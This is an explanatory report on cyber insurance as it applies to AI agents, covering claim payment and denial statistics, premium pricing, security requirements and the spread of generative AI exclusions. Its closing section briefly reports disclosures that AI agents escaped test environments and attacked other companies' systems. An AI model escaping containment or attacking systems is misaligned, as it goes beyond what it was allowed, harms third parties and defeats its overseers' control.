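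An answer that was true on the insurance application can also become false when a company deploys an agent. An agent usually logs in with a stored digital key because it has no phone to receive a code. If the wholesaler gives its agent administrator rights halfway through the year, the wholesaler may no longer require multi-factor authentication for all administrative access. Its answer was true when it applied, so the insurer couldn't rescind for misrepresentation. But under an exclusion like Columbia's, which required Cottage to keep its controls running continuously, the insurer could argue that the wholesaler broke its promise the day it gave the agent those rights.

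## How often cyber claims are paid

Very few cyber claims lead to a lawsuit or a rescission. US insurers received 33,561 cyber claims in 2023, according to the *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents the state regulators. The next edition, *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market*, gives nearly 50,000 for 2024, though insurers also began using a new reporting form that year, which may explain some of the increase. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) gives 56,323 for 2025.

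These counts leave out foreign insurers, which collected about a fifth of US cyber premiums in 2025. Most US cyber policies are endorsements that add a little cyber cover to another policy (Hemenway, 2026, *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements*). But endorsements produced only 5 percent of the claims insurers closed in 2024, so the statistics mostly describe dedicated cyber policies.

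### What Willis and Coalition measured

The most reassuring figures come from *Cyber Claims in Focus 2026* (2026) by Willis, an insurance broker. The report draws on about 5,500 claims from more than 95 countries, dating from 2013 to January 2026. Willis found that insurance covered more than 95 percent of the average data breach loss and 90 percent of the average first-party loss. Both percentages are shares of the money lost, so they don't show what share of claims insurers paid.

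They probably aren't the share of all the money lost, either. Willis puts insurers' total payments at around $1 billion, or roughly $180,000 per claim. But Libatique's *Willis finds cyber coverage adequate for most breaches and first-party losses* quotes a Willis director who puts the average claim at about $3.3 million. If that average applied to all 5,500 claims, the losses would total about $18 billion, and insurers would have paid less than 6 percent of them. Presumably Willis calculated its averages from a much smaller group of claims. It may also have left out retentions or losses above the policy limit.

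Coalition, a cyber insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders, reports in its *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) that 64 percent of the claims it closed in 2025 left the policyholder with no out-of-pocket loss. A policyholder can pay nothing because Coalition covered the loss, because a bank returned the stolen money, or because nothing was lost. Coalition's *Dispelling the Myth That 'Cyber Insurance Doesn't Pay Claims'* explains that its policies include some legal and investigative help that the retention doesn't apply to, so a false alarm that investigators clear up in a few hours can count towards the 64 percent.

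The other 36 percent are just as mixed. They would include both a business that recovered all but a $10,000 retention on a $300,000 loss and one whose insurer denied the whole claim for a loss of the same size.

Both companies benefit if people believe that cyber insurance pays. Coalition wrote *Dispelling the Myth* to help brokers answer customers who doubt it, but the paper openly discusses a much less flattering figure from NetDiligence, which collects claims data from insurers. NetDiligence found that insurance covered only 32 percent of total incident costs. The share was 69 percent for small and midsize businesses and 27 percent for large ones.

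Coalition says this is because large companies choose to bear more of their own losses. Their retentions average about $1.8 million, against $41,000 for smaller businesses. This explanation is reasonable for retentions, since a company that picks a $1.8 million retention knows how much it is keeping. It is less convincing for limits, because businesses often don't know how large a loss could be. Risk & Insurance's *Ransomware and Third-Party Vendors Drive Highest Cyber Insurance Losses, Willis Report Finds* (2026) describes a manufacturer whose plants were disrupted for weeks by ransomware. Its total costs exceeded $80 million, and the lost business alone exhausted its policy limit.

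The share of costs that insurers pay also varies widely by industry. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), retailers' ransomware incidents cost an average of $444,000 and insurers paid $441,000. Manufacturers got back about half of their costs, and healthcare organisations got back 44 percent.

### Unpaid and denied claims

The regulators' figures look worse than any of these. In 2024, insurers closed almost three times as many cyber claims without a payment as with one.

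| Type of policy | Closed with payment | Closed without payment | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 8,838 | 16,422 | 35% |
| Excess | 514 | 10,802 | 5% |
| Endorsement | 589 | 1,331 | 31% |
| All | 9,941 | 28,555 | 26% |

Excess policies distort the total. An excess policy pays only after the policies beneath it have paid up to their limits, as Liberty's would have done for Southwest after the first $50 million. A company with several layers of cover will often notify every insurer after a serious incident, because an insurer could deny a claim reported late. One incident can then appear as several claims, even though the loss usually doesn't reach the upper layers. Excess policies made up 3.3 percent of cyber policies in 2024 but 29 percent of closed claims.

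That still leaves about 65 percent of closed claims on primary policies unpaid. Some of these losses were smaller than the retention, and some reports were precautionary or turned out to be false alarms. Home insurers had the same argument in 2026, after the ratings firm Weiss found that 15 large companies had closed at least half of their homeowner claims without payment. Recamara reports in *Triple-I challenges 'misleading' framing of unpaid claims data* that Weiss called this a sharp rise in denials. The insurers' trade body, Triple-I, accepted the numbers but disputed that description.

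Triple-I's *Understanding Claims Closed Without Payment* (2026) correctly distinguishes unpaid claims from denied ones, but its list of legitimate reasons for not paying includes that "the loss is not covered under the terms of the policy", which is what an insurer says when it denies a claim. Denied claims are therefore counted among the unpaid ones, and the regulators' data doesn't separate them. On these figures alone, the denial rate for primary policies could be from zero to 65 percent.

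Suppose the wholesaler has a $50,000 retention. Its agent overpays a supplier by $30,000, and the wholesaler reports this in case the loss grows. The insurer closes the claim without payment, as the wholesaler expected. If the agent instead overpays by $500,000 and the insurer decides that no covered event occurred, that claim also closes without payment, and the regulators would count the two claims identically.

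The "paid" column, by contrast, can overstate how fully insurers cover losses, because a claim counts as paid even if the insurer pays only a small part of it. The $250,000 that HSB offered CiCi on a loss of more than $1.2 million would count as a payment. About 18 percent of the claims reported for 2024 also hadn't closed, and large or disputed claims are likely to stay open longest.

Several denial rates circulate online, but Coalition couldn't trace them to any study. Trade articles attribute the figure "44% of claims are denied" to the data company Advisen, whose long-standing editors say it never published reports on cyber claim denials. Another popular statistic, attributed to Coalition, is that 82% of denied claims involved no multi-factor authentication. Coalition says this is false and that it has never published data on denials.

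A figure like the invented 82 percent would matter most for safety if it were real, but none of the Willis, Coalition or NAIC figures compares claims from businesses with and without a given safeguard.

### How disputes reach court

The lawsuits don't provide a denial rate either, because the disputes that reach court are unlike the rest. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1982) gives the classic explanation. Insurers pay clearly good claims and policyholders drop hopeless ones, so the cases left are mostly those in which the two sides disagree about who would win.

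A simple version of the argument runs as follows. Suppose a claim is worth $1 million and a trial would cost each side $150,000. The insured thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, so it should accept any offer above $550,000 ($700,000 minus its legal costs). The insurer puts the insured's chance at 50 percent and should pay up to $650,000 to avoid the trial. They can settle for $600,000. If their estimates are 80 and 40 percent instead, the insured wants at least $650,000 and the insurer will offer at most $550,000, so they go to court. In general, they have no deal to make when

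(a − b)·L > c

where a and b are the insured's and the insurer's estimates of the insured's chance of winning, L is the amount in dispute and c is the two sides' combined legal costs.

Small claims therefore rarely get to trial, even when the two sides disagree strongly. With the same 80 and 40 percent estimates but only $200,000 at stake, the insured's expected gain from a trial is $10,000. It should accept almost any offer, and an insurer that can wait may make a very low one. The wholesaler's dispute would probably be settled this way, leaving no public record.

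Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about half of trials. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee conclude that the evidence doesn't support this prediction well, but that the basic point about unrepresentative cases holds under nearly every model of litigation and has a lot of evidence behind it.

Only some of the cases that courts decide have published rulings, which introduces a further selection effect. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990), which compares published and unpublished employment discrimination cases, warns that this selection makes it hazardous to generalise from appeals.

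However, *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) found that the average settlement in New York data was very close to the average court judgment. This may mean that cases that settle are much like those that don't, although the paper also shows that standard selection models can fit the same data. Even if the two groups are similar, the comparison leaves out claims that insurers paid promptly or that policyholders abandoned.

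### When a few large claims fail

If the claims that reach court tend to be large, insurers could pay nearly every claim and still refuse much of the money claimed. Willis' director told Libatique that incidents above $10 million are about 5 percent of claims but close to 90 percent of total cost. An insurer that received 95 claims of $100,000 and five of $17 million, with no retentions, would have roughly that split of claims and costs.

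| What the insurer does | Share of claims paid | Share of money paid |
|---|---|---|
| Pays everything | 100% | 100% |
| Refuses one large claim | 99% | 82% |
| Refuses all five large claims | 95% | 10% |
| Refuses 50 small claims | 50% | 95% |

In the third row, the insurer can truthfully advertise that it pays 95 percent of claims, or that the average claimant recovers 95 percent of its loss, even though it has refused every claim that could have bankrupted a customer. In the last row, the share of money paid is high, but half of the customers get nothing. A reader needs both columns, and preferably separate results for large claims.

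Coalition notes that in NetDiligence's data, one claim of more than $500 million cut the average share of losses that insurance paid for large businesses from 42 percent in 2020 to 13 percent in 2021. The drop doesn't show that the insurer refused to pay, because a loss that large can exceed the policy limit.

### A new line with few claims

Insurers pay thousands of cyber claims a year, and Coalition alone paid more than $315 million in 2025. These figures are decent evidence against the strongest version of the sceptics' case. A deployer whose loss plainly fits its policy should expect to be paid, at least if the loss is of ordinary size.

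Agent failures may not resemble past cyber claims. In NetDiligence's data, criminals caused between 97 and 100 percent of claims in each year from 2020 to 2024, so the data include almost nothing like an agent misreading invoices without an attacker. Willis says that AI isn't yet a stand-alone cause of cyber claims. According to Risk & Insurance, Willis also considers standard cyber policies less likely to cover revenue lost to an AI system's false output when there was no covered network outage.

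Exclusions can also make a payment rate look better. A business that knows its policy excludes agent mistakes will often not claim for one, so the loss never enters the statistics. An insurer with very narrow AI cover could therefore report that it pays nearly all of its claims. Many policies have no clear exclusion, however. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that researchers at the think tank RAND found most insurers had declared no position on AI losses.

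Early results from dedicated AI policies will be weak evidence of how often insurers pay claims. An insurer that denied one claim in 20 at random would still have about a 21 percent chance of paying all of its first 30 claims. It will take longer to learn how often insurers pay large claims, because those are rare. Only 66 of the 8,936 claims from smaller companies in NetDiligence's financial analysis cost $5 million or more, and at that rate a new line of insurance would have about four among its first 500 claims. Nobody has the data to say whether agents will produce large losses more or less often than hackers do.

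Sellers of AI insurance could help by publishing how many claims they deny, how large those claims are, and which policy term they relied on for each denial. If a safeguard was missing, it would be especially useful to know whether its absence contributed to the loss.

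## Whether cyber insurers rewarded better security

A safeguard can lower a business's premium, which saves it money even if it never files a claim. In the United States, the size of that saving is partly public because state regulators require licensed insurers to file the formulas they use to set prices.

### How a cyber premium is calculated

Most formulas start with a base rate that depends on the size of the business, then multiply it by a series of factors. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, collected rate schedules from 26 insurers in California and worked through one of them for a retailer with $50 million in yearly revenue. Its base rate is $5,225. Choosing a $1 million limit multiplies this by 1, and a $25,000 retention multiplies it by 0.95. Retailers fall into hazard class 2, which has a factor of 1. The premium is therefore:

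$5,225 × 1 × 0.95 × 1 = $4,964

Changing one thing at a time shows how much each factor matters.

| Change to the retailer's policy or business | Yearly premium |
|---|---|
| None | $4,964 |
| $10 million in revenue instead of $50 million | $1,818 |
| $3 million limit | $6,180 |
| $100,000 retention | $4,285 |
| Hazard class 4 instead of 2 | $9,456 |
| Underwriter gives a 25 percent discount | $3,723 |
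| Underwriter adds 25 percent | $6,205 |

The last two rows draw on other schedules. Woods and colleagues found that underwriters have discretion over many adjustments for a customer's characteristics, often within a range of 0.75 to 1.25. If the underwriter used the whole range for security, excellent security would save this retailer $1,241 a year compared with average security. Revenue affects premiums far more, with some insurers charging their largest customers 100 times as much as their smallest, but businesses won't reduce their revenue to save on insurance.

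The approval step in the earlier example cost $40,000 a year, and no discount on a $4,964 premium could pay for that. The pricing may still be sound, because an insurer that expects to pay out less than $5,000 a year on a policy has less than $5,000 to give back, however good the customer's security becomes. Even perfect risk-based pricing gives a strong incentive only where the insurer expects large losses and has agreed to cover most of them.

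In *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) coded by theme the contents of 235 filings that insurers had made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. The filings contained 34 different security questionnaires and 69 different rate schedules. Nineteen of the schedules used flat rates, 11 adjusted a base rate only for factors other than security, and 39 adjusted it partly for security.

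Flat rates were mostly for small businesses. In one example from slides by Romanosky and colleagues, the insurer assumed a 0.2 percent yearly chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It charged $153 so that 35 percent of the price would remain after the expected loss. The price did not depend on the customer's security, so a business that used no passwords would have paid the same amount.

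The schedules that did include security questions could give the answers real weight. The two questions on one schedule in the slides are whether the business has an information security policy and whether it reviews the policy every year. The schedule multiplies the price by 0.80 to 0.90 if both answers are yes, and by 1.10 to 1.20 if both are no. Industry factors for non-financial companies run from 0.85 to 1.20, so these two answers could matter about as much as the customer's industry. But a business could earn the discount just by writing a policy and reviewing it every year.

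The questionnaires had a similar weakness. The median questionnaire had 26 questions, many about how much sensitive data the business held. Questions about written policies mostly covered whether the policies existed, not what they required. Only one questionnaire asked how much the business spent on security.

These filings contain the formula but not the price an underwriter finally charged, and they don't link prices to later claims, so Romanosky and colleagues couldn't test whether the businesses that got discounts were safer. The filings also leave out most insurers in the "surplus lines" market, which don't have to file their rates.

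### Where the factors came from

In 56 of the filings, the insurer explained to the regulator how it set its prices. Many admitted to having little data. One wrote that "we have not experienced any claims over the past three years". Several copied their competitors, which the researchers' slides describe as using "someone else's guess". Another used ten years of trends from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage things like pension plans, because the policies had similar limits.

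Insurance professionals told Romanosky and colleagues that copying other insurers' pricing was normal. This is sensible when a product is new, but it is a poor way to find out which safeguards work. If one insurer guesses that a written security policy deserves a 15 percent discount and five others copy it, the discount looks like an industry consensus even though nobody has checked it against losses.

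### Schwarcz and Wolff's case against the insurers

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would act as private regulators and update their requirements every year, much faster than a government could. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that the market grew but insurers didn't take on this role. They say most insurers simply price by revenue and industry, so businesses learn that better security won't lower their premiums.

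"Most" seems too strong, at least for the filed formulas, given the count of 39 schedules out of 69. Schwarcz and Wolff's claim about the amounts is better supported, since revenue can change a premium a hundredfold, while a typical security adjustment changes it by a quarter. Hyperexponential, which sells pricing software to insurers, notes in a guide that the cost of an interruption grows with revenue, and the cost of a privacy breach with the number of records. Revenue is a reasonable measure of how much a business can lose, but pricing on it doesn't reward better security.

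Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers didn't do better partly because their questionnaires miss how well a business has set up its safeguards, such as whether it encrypts its data properly. Insurers could inspect the systems themselves, but Schwarcz and Wolff report that many stick to questionnaires for fear of losing clients. CSIS similarly concludes that cyber insurance matured without developing a way to verify customers' controls.

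Insurers also lacked data. For years, US law required businesses to report breaches of personal information but not most other attacks, and many victims kept quiet to protect their reputations. Congress didn't pass a general reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022. Attackers also change their methods, so old claims can be a bad guide to new ones. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, which suggests that the earlier prices had been much too low.

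This last problem may be milder for AI agents, because an agent that misreads an invoice isn't looking for a way around the wholesaler's defences. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that accidents are in theory easier to predict, but expect AI to change too fast for insurers to benefit, except in narrow uses where a system has been running for some time. Paying invoices might well become one of those uses, if deployers keep the same model long enough for its errors to show a pattern.

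### Reports that lawyers don't want

After a breach, an insurer usually pays for lawyers and for forensic investigators to find out how the attackers got in. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that the insurer almost never sees the investigators' findings in writing, which limits what it can learn from the attacks it pays for.

Researchers interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. All 23 lawyers said they didn't always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5 percent of cases.

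The lawyers' main worry is that customers who sue over the breach will get hold of the report. US law often keeps communications with a lawyer confidential, including the work of experts the lawyer hires, but a 2020 ruling involving the bank Capital One made many lawyers doubt that this protection covers breach reports. One said he got written reports about 75 percent of the time before the ruling and at most 25 percent of the time since. Lawyers especially dislike written recommendations. If a report lists nine improvements and the client makes only three, the other six become evidence against the client after the next breach.

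Sharing a report with the insurer might also end its confidentiality, so lawyers usually brief insurers by phone. An insurance broker described lawyers who showed slides but wouldn't allow screenshots. Insurers mostly accept this because they would also have to pay for any lawsuit, and because some fear losing customers if they insist on seeing the report. One underwriter said that after 2020 their company rebuilt its ransomware model from the underwriter's own understanding "and not from real data".

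Some lawyers said they also held back because the insurer might use the report to deny the claim or raise the premium. An insurer that searches application forms for false answers after a loss may save money on that claim, but it gives customers and their lawyers a reason to hide facts that would help it price the next policy. One insurer tried holding discussions only after it had paid the claim, so that customers could speak freely. Customers often still held back, perhaps because the insurer could refuse to renew their policies and sometimes did.

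Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are, and they chose people known for this work instead of sampling at random. But they sent their findings to everyone they had interviewed and got mostly positive responses. The lawyers also came from 70 percent of the firms that had relationships with more than two major cyber insurers, so a large part of the market probably worked this way. That may be changing, as they heard of a foreign insurer that refused to pay until it saw the report, and of another that had drafted a policy requiring customers to hand over every report.

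Help after a breach is valuable to the insured and can reduce the loss, but it doesn't give a business any reason to prevent the breach. Lawyers who keep the findings out of writing can also make another breach more likely. An AI agent's logs exist whether or not anyone writes a report, but a lawyer could still refuse to share them.

### Refusing cover after the ransomware losses

The best evidence for the insurers is their response to ransomware. According to a speaker in the minutes of an NAIC working group (2024), underwriters stressed two-factor authentication and segmented backups, which are kept apart from the rest of the network so that attackers can't easily lock them too. Application forms reflect the change. Romanosky and colleagues found that in older questionnaires, insurers asked about two-factor authentication less often than about basics such as antivirus software. By December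 2025, At-Bay was asking near the top of its *Cyber Renewal Insurance Application* (2025) whether the customer enforces multi-factor authentication on all email and remote access.

Refusing cover is a much stronger incentive than a discount. The retailer above could gain at most $1,241 from a generous underwriter, but if it can't buy insurance, it has to bear a possible $1 million loss itself, and it may lose clients who require their suppliers to have insurance. An insurer can also refuse cover if it is confident that businesses without a safeguard are unprofitable to insure, even if it doesn't know exactly how much the safeguard is worth.

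This approach doesn't reward businesses for exceeding the minimum. Once a business has multi-factor authentication, it gains nothing from its insurer by moving to a version that is harder to bypass. An insurer that turns away careless businesses also improves its own results without improving security if those businesses stay careless.

Many businesses evidently improved their security, since nearly all users of Marsh's application tool now say they have multi-factor authentication. Insurers probably deserve some of the credit, but software companies were also promoting multi-factor authentication, and ransomware attacks must have frightened many businesses that had never applied for insurance. Nobody seems to have separated these causes by comparing similar businesses that did and didn't face an insurer's demand.

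A yes-or-no question also leaves the insurer relying on the customer's word, as Travelers did with ICS. Some insurers now check part of the answer themselves. Coalition's *Cyber insurance pricing shouldn’t be a secret* describes constant scans of the internet for weaknesses, which the company uses to set prices and warn customers. The warnings may matter more than the pricing, because a business that learns of a weakness in its network usually has good reason to fix it. But Coalition's account is marketing, and it doesn't compare customers who got warnings with similar ones who didn't.

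### Whether the required controls prevent losses

Requirements make businesses safer only if insurers require the right things. The best-known study of whether they do is *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh. The researchers matched records of claims and incidents with hundreds of responses to Marsh's self-assessment questionnaire, then compared businesses that said they had a given control with those that said they didn't.

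Marsh McLennan (2023) reported that the most effective security measure it studied was automated hardening, which means using software to apply secure settings to servers and other systems. It found that organisations with automated hardening were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident. According to Computer Weekly's *Prioritise automated hardening over traditional cyber controls, says report*, insurers had more commonly required three other measures: multi-factor authentication, software that watches devices for signs of attack, and tighter control of administrator accounts. If Marsh McLennan is right, insurers were pushing their customers towards useful measures but not the most useful one.

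The company announced a "direct link" between controls and lower risk, but the study can't separate the effect of a control from the kind of business that buys it. In a hypothetical case where hardening does nothing, half of all businesses are careful and have a 1 percent yearly chance of an incident, and the other half have a 6 percent chance. If 90 percent of the careful businesses and 10 percent of the others use hardening, then 1.5 percent of the businesses with hardening will have an incident each year, against 5.5 percent of those without it, so hardening would appear to cut the risk by almost three quarters.

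A sixfold difference is harder to explain this way, because careful businesses would have to be at least six times safer for other reasons. So hardening probably helps, though the true effect is probably smaller than sixfold, since the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high.

Smaller effects are easier to attribute to other differences between businesses. In a follow-up, Marsh McLennan found that businesses that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a material cyber event, according to Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan Research Finds Cyber Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Likelihood*. Rehearsals prepare staff to respond once attackers get in, which might stop a small incident from becoming a material one, but it's at least as likely that businesses that rehearse have fewer material events because they are careful in other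 ways. TechIntelPro's *Marsh McLennan Incident Response Cuts Cyber Risk* adds that multi-factor authentication designed to resist phishing cut the likelihood of a breach by 9 percent compared with the standard kind, though that difference could also reflect which businesses buy it.

Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* uses security data from Bitsight, a company that rates organisations from the outside, so it doesn't rely on customers describing their own security. It compared thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with others that hadn't, and found a statistically significant correlation between Bitsight's data and incidents. This helps with pricing, because an insurer can charge hardened businesses less even if hardening isn't the reason they are safe. But a discount or requirement for a security control also leads other businesses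 to buy it, and they become safer only if the control itself works.

Insurers are in the best position to test whether a security control reduces claims. An insurer could offer the control free to a randomly chosen half of its customers and compare the two groups' claims after a few years. An insurer covering AI agents could run the same test on an approval step for payments, and it would get results sooner if agents make costly mistakes more often than hackers break in.

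Trout and colleagues compared the loss ratios (the share of premiums that goes on claims) of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups. They found that the quarter of groups with the lowest ratios beat the market by an average of 29 percent over eight years. They argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain such a wide gap, so careful selection of customers, required controls and advice must also contribute.

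A low loss ratio doesn't show that an insurer made its customers safer. An insurer can also lower the ratio by charging more, paying fewer claims or selecting careful customers, and the best five of any 20 insurers will beat the average partly through luck. Beazley and Corvus, which combine cover with security services, report good results. This suggests that the services may help, but the two insurers may also attract customers who already care about security. Trout and colleagues identify one reason cyber insurance may have been an unusually hard case. Criminals may attack more often when they know that an insurer will pay the ransom, a problem that doesn't arise with an agent's honest mistakes.

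### Eight quarters of price cuts

Insurers toughened their requirements when cover was scarce and expensive and customers had little choice, but those conditions have changed. US cyber insurance prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row, according to AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). The market's loss ratio rose to 53 in 2025, above 50 for the first time since the pandemic-era surge in ransomware.

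A loss ratio of 53 percent leaves insurers 47 cents of each premium dollar for expenses and profit, so it isn't a crisis. The ratio rose 4.3 points from 2024, but a price cut of about 8 percent with no change in claims would explain that, so the increase doesn't prove that insurers have started accepting careless customers. Claims by third parties are rising by about 30 percent and take longer to settle, so the final figure for 2025 could be worse.

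*US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* (2026) reports that AM Best still expects the global market to remain stable and credits "disciplined underwriting". Discipline here mainly means staying solvent, which an insurer can do by charging enough on average and keeping its limits low, even if it can't tell careful customers from careless ones. Surplus lines insurers now collect nearly two-thirds of US cyber premiums, so researchers can no longer learn from public filings how most of the market prices security.

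Competition probably weakens some incentives more than others. Security discounts shrink as prices fall. One insurer in the Woods study cut its price by more than 40 percent after nine years, and a 40 percent cut would reduce the retailer's possible security discount from $1,241 to $745. Refusing to insure a business that fails a security test works only while other insurers refuse too, and such a business can now shop around more easily. Insurers will probably keep offering help after a breach the longest because customers like it, but it does the least to prevent losses.

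Fred Eslami of AM Best says that for several years, large companies with sophisticated security have moved some or all of their cyber cover from commercial insurers to captives, which are insurers they own. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, though the companies may have other reasons for moving, such as more control over claims.

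## What existing business policies now say about AI agents

Few businesses have an insurance policy written for AI agents. When an agent makes an expensive mistake, most will have to claim under a general liability, cyber or professional liability policy drafted without agents in mind. Insurers have started to revise these policies, mostly by adding exclusions.

### The standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts the forms that most American general liability policies build on. In July 2025 it published exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints the three general liability versions, each only a few lines long.

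| Form | Policy it changes | Harms it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in Google's AI-written search summaries (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 both remove the cover that a smaller company would need in a suit like that.

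None of these forms matters for the wholesaler's overpayments, which a general liability policy wouldn't cover anyway.

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images or code. This definition seems to cover an agent even if its deployer argues that the harm came from an action, such as switching on a machine, and not from creating content. The definition depends on what the system can do, not what it was doing when the harm occurred, and agents built on language models can all write text. Trout and colleagues find the definition workable for an exclusion but object that it treats agents and simple chatbots alike, although their risks are very different.

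The definition is less clear for other kinds of AI. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated camera system that passes a run of defective products before anyone notices. The system was trained on data, but it produces only a pass or a fail. An insurer would call that a "response". The manufacturer would answer that nobody describes a pass-or-fail result as generative AI, and it might well win, since courts read unclear exclusions against the insurer.

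ISO's wording also doesn't specify whose AI has to be involved. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filling Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade body Big "I", reports a warning that definitions in insurers' filings don't separate a company's own AI tools from services it gets from others. A builder that never uses AI could therefore have a claim denied because its architect used it.

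Some insurers have written their own definitions of AI, with mixed results. Reuters' *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (2025) found that Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". Philadelphia Insurance defined generative AI as the content that an AI tool produces, then withdrew the filing. Insurers that use wording like this risk losing in court, as HSB did over its badly drafted ransomware endorsement.

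### Berkley's broader exclusion

In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, as quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. The exclusion also extends to failing to identify AI-made content from a third party, the insured's own procedures for AI, and any breach of a legal duty concerning AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

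These policies mostly cover financial harm, so the exclusion could remove cover for far more agent failures than ISO's forms do. If an accountant's AI agent misfiles a client's tax return, the accountant's errors and omissions policy would normally cover the client's claim, but with Berkley's exclusion attached it probably would not. The exclusion may also apply if the accountant used no AI but relied on a document that a fraudster had forged with AI.

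The exclusion applies however careful the policyholder is. An accounting firm that checks every return its agent prepares loses the same cover as one that checks none. Both would have a strong incentive to avoid mistakes, but only because they would be effectively uninsured and bear the full cost themselves.

A company that uses AI in nearly everything could argue that the exclusion leaves it with almost no cover, and that argument should get stronger as companies use AI for more of their work. The Fifth Circuit refused to accept such a result in Southwest's case, but another court enforced an equally plain exclusion against P.F. Chang's.

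### How far the exclusions have spread

In most states, an insurer has to file a new form with the regulator before using it. Once the insurer can use the form, it may add the form to every policy of a certain type, to the policies of a few customers it considers risky, or to none. Big "I" describes filed forms as a "back-pocket tool".

Regulators have rarely rejected insurers' requests to exclude AI. According to CSIS, the news site The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80 percent of these requests. Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, put approvals at just over 41 percent and rejections at under 1 percent. These figures are probably compatible, because the other 58 percent in Insuraviews' count had presumably not received a decision or didn't need one. If so, regulators approved at least 97 percent of the filings they decided on. They objected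 to overly broad wording, poor definitions, conflicts with state AI laws, and clauses that removed the insurer's duty to defend.

The largest count of generative AI exclusions comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. It found 4,078 state-level records by 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them already in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). There were none a year earlier. But an insurer that files one exclusion in 40 states would presumably create 40 records, so the number of insurers is much smaller. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers with filings in 2026, and Insuraviews found that seven insurers made over 60 percent of the filings it tracked.

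A record in force means only that the insurer may use the form, which could be on any number of policies, including none. The headline of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), treats the 2,369 records as policies. The article reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April, but that doesn't show whether any of these insurers has attached a form to a customer's policy.

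The number of policies with an exclusion is unknown. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped draft the exclusion forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The broker Gallagher writes in *What construction companies should know* that one of the forms, CG 40 47, is "beginning to appear" on policies. A partner at Clyde & Co told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication of how widely insurers intend to use the forms.

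The exclusions are also spread unevenly across the layers of a company's insurance. Insurers filed about 40 percent of them for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after the main policy reaches its limit. Suppose a deployer has a $1 million general liability policy without an AI exclusion and a $10 million umbrella policy with one. If its agent contributes to a $5 million injury, the first insurer pays $1 million, the second pays nothing, and the deployer owes the other $4 million. A deployer that checked only its main policy for exclusions would think it had $11 million of cover for such injuries.

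Lam defends the exclusions, arguing that underwriters who can't exclude a risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. A builder is indeed better off with a policy that excludes AI than with no policy. But businesses have few ways to replace the lost coverage. According to Rosanes, companies could already buy separate cyber policies when ISO removed cyber losses from general liability, but no insurer offers a comparable AI replacement in the market where state regulators review policy forms. A few specialist insurers do sell policies written for AI.

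Because the forms are optional, insurers could use them to reward safety. An insurer might add CG 40 47 to the policies of customers whose agents work unsupervised and leave it off for customers who can show that a person checks the agents' work. For a deployer with a lot to lose, keeping that coverage would be worth much more than a premium discount. Insuraviews' presenters predict that some insurers will exclude AI entirely, while others will make an exception for AI use that the customer has disclosed and can have audited. Nobody has yet published evidence of insurers distinguishing between customers in this way.

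### Exclusions written for agents

Cyber insurers began reviewing their policy wording after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) names MSIG, QBE and Beazley among these insurers. The incidents caused no reported damage, but they exposed a problem with policies that describe an attacker in terms that fit a human criminal.

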